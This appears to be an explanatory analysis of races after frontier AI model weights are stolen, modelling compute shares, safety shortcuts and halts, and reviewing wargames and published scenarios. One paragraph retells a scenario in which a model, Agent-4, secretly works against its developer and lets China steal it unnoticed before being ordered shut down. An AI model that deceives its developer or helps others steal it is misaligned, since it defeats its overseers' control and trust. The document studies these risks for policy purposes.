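The next table starts from the basic case and changes a single input until the thief draws level or wins. "Draws level" means the thief is at least as fast as the victim or, in the last two rows, closes the gap in some other way.

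| Input | In the basic case | Thief can draw level | Thief wins if λ = 1 | Thief wins if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's research share | 50% | below 40% | below 30% | below 23% |
| Share of China's chips in the project | 67% | above 83% | impossible | impossible |
| China's total stock (H100e) | 3.5 million | above 4.3 million | above 5.8 million | above 7.7 million |
| Compute the thief saves by skipping safety work | none | above 24% | above 65% | above 120% |
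| Length of the victim's halt | none | 3.7 months (3.3 if λ = 0.5) | 5.9 months | 4.4 months |
| Starting position | 3 months behind | level | 2.9 months ahead | 1.4 months ahead |

Uncertainty about China's compute stock matters most for the speed ratio. The thief becomes faster than OpenAI at 4.3 million H100e, which is within the projected range of 3.5 to 5 million, so it is unclear which side would be faster. But even 5 million would not be enough for the thief to win. The victim's research share is less likely to decide the result, because the thief wins only if that share is below 30% of the victim's compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to be well above that.

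If the thief saves 24%, the upper estimate given earlier, by skipping safety work, it only matches the developer's speed and stays three months behind.

Changing λ alone never reverses the basic case, but a lower λ brings the two speeds closer together, so a shorter halt by the victim is enough for the thief to overtake it.

Growth in compute also affects the required length of the victim's halt more than it affects any other input. If compute on both sides grows fourfold a year, the thief needs a halt of 4.5 months at the start of the race to win, instead of 5.9 months. If the thief's compute only doubles in a year while the victim's grows fourfold, which is closer to the projection for China, the halt has to last 7.6 months. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were far shorter than any of these.

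### Several changes at once

A thief could benefit from several of these inputs together. Suppose China has 5 million H100e, so the project has 3 million for research and works 1.15 times as fast as OpenAI. It finishes in month 10.4, too late to win. If it also saves 7% by skipping safety work, it finishes in month 9.7 and would win if the victim halted completely for about three weeks. If it saves 24%, it finishes in month 8.4 and wins without any halt at λ = 1, but still loses by a month at λ = 0.5.

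So a Chinese thief can overtake OpenAI, but only if most of the uncertain estimates fall in its favour and OpenAI does nothing. At λ = 1, OpenAI beats even the strongest of these thieves if it moves to 80% research within the first seven months.

Whether it would do so depends first on detection, and respondents to Dean's small poll put the odds of detection within a month at roughly even. Officials would then have to agree on what the news meant. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American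 lead to reach an understanding with China. The exercise did not involve a theft, but a victim's government would face the same disagreement while the thief was working.

### A race too short for the thief

A thief that works faster than its victim can still finish second if the capability both want is close. Suppose the capability is only five months of the victim's work past the stolen version, and the thief, a domestic rival, starts three months behind. The victim has two months of work left, and the rival has five months left at the victim's pace. The rival works almost twice as fast, so it finishes in 2.6 months, after the victim.

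The table gives the shortest race that this rival could win.

| Starting gap | Shortest race if λ = 1 | Shortest race if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 months | 4.1 months | 7.0 months |
| 3 months | 6.1 months | 10.5 months |

The time needed to get the stolen model running therefore matters more for a domestic rival than for China. Cutting the gap from three months to one would let the rival overtake the developer in a third of the time. A thief that progresses more slowly than the developer would still lose, but by less.

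romeo (2025), in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, gives a similar role to the length of the race. The story splits in two when AI becomes better at coding than any human. In one branch, AI reaches superintelligence within a few months, and the United States is still ahead. In the other it takes about 18 months, and China edges into the lead by making more chips and robots. The Chinese lead in that branch comes mainly from production and not from stolen weights, but a thief that could expand its chip supply faster than its victim would benefit from a long race in the same way.

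The losing side might not accept the result of a short race. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945. If America were about to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider drastic action, such as strikes on American data centres. By that argument, even a thief with no chance of overtaking the developer could be dangerous once it is close enough to see that it is about to lose.

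### What happened in exercises and other scenarios

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the largest published collection of games that include thefts. It covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, and race towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

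Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Late in a game, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI while the other led in hacking, and a successful theft on the last turn could change the race at once. Teams that pooled their defences could still lose their secrets on a dice roll. Sometimes nobody reacted to a theft, and both blocs could then deploy their systems. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, which is closer to catching up than to overtaking.

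No team in the games chose to delay deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. Real companies did pause in 2026, so the games may understate how often a victim slows down. Partnerships between the American government and AI companies very rarely involved the Defense Production Act, so the case where the government doubles the victim's chips looks less likely. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the most recent games, China took Taiwan's chip factories by force. That would cut off most of the victim's new chips but leave it the ones it already had, so it would help a thief more in a long race.

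These results are a poor guide to how often a thief would end up ahead. They come from the memories of three facilitators, who had filled in a standard form for only 17 of the 43 games. For most of the period, the game also combined researchers, data and compute in a single score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues added a separate rule for compute after a player asked for one. The ratio of research compute decides most of the cases above, so a game that doesn't track compute separately can't test them.

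Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an exercise run by the AI 2027 team in which he played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and his instructions began with rolling dice. In another run, the AIs won even though the players gave China an unusually careful and competent government. China could not get the deal it wanted, partly because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left it too little time to close the compute gap. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of such simulations. RAND uses them to prepare policymakers for a crisis rather than to estimate who would win.

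A thief does get ahead in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on AI 2027 with three American companies close together at the front. China steals Agent-2 early in 2027 and Agent-4 in October. Agent-4 is secretly working against its developer, OpenBrain, and lets the second theft succeed without anyone in America noticing. Tests then suggest that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. China's DeepCent, whose own model has learned much from the stolen one, is ahead by early November. The president responds by forcing OpenBrain to sell most of its compute to an American rival.

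In this story, DeepCent draws close by stealing twice and takes the lead when the victim shuts down its best model, rather than by working faster. In the terms used above, the shutdown makes the starting gap negative. The American merger that follows is the same kind of response as doubling the victim's chips, though it moves chips from one company to another.

### Common errors

People often assume that the thief responds to the theft as well as it can while the victim changes nothing. The thief merges its nation's chips, stops serving customers and skips safety work, but the victim still uses only half its compute for research. A Chinese project with 3 million H100e for research is 1.15 times as fast as OpenAI if OpenAI uses 50% of its compute for research, but only 0.72 times as fast if OpenAI raises that share to 80%. The opposite error is to assume that the victim's government notices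 the theft and merges its companies' chips at once, although the thief's government could have started merging chips months earlier.

Equal benchmark scores are a poor sign of equal research speed, because a thief running stolen weights gets the victim's score without any of the victim's chips. In all five cases, the thief starts with a model as good as the one the victim had three months earlier, yet the speed ratios run from 0.27 to 1.95. Anyone who predicts the winner from a leaderboard, without estimating both sides' research compute, is probably treating equal scores as equal speed.

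A lead given in months is hard to interpret without the speed of work it assumes. The three-month gap in the cases is three months of OpenAI's work with half its compute in research. The same work would take OpenAI 1.9 months with 80% of its compute in research, or one month with its chips doubled, and it would take the Chinese project 3.7 months. A three-month pause would be safe against the Chinese project, which would still be about half a month behind when the pause ended, but the domestic rival would pass the victim after a month and a half. An official who hears only "three months" might think the pause is safe against both. Two estimates can also seem to conflict because they use months of work at different speeds.

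Scenarios and games are easy to mistake for evidence, especially when several agree. The variation with three American companies deliberately keeps the timeline of *AI 2027*, and the same group published both. If a theft brings China close to the leader in both stories, that is largely one group's judgement repeated. The mistake usually shows when a writer cites DeepCent's actions or its two-month lag as if someone had observed them. Authors also often stop believing parts of their own stories. After finishing the 2032 story, romeo talked to experts and decided that China would probably take longer to master advanced chipmaking than the story assumes. This lowered romeo's estimate of the chance of the story's pace from 50% to about 30%.
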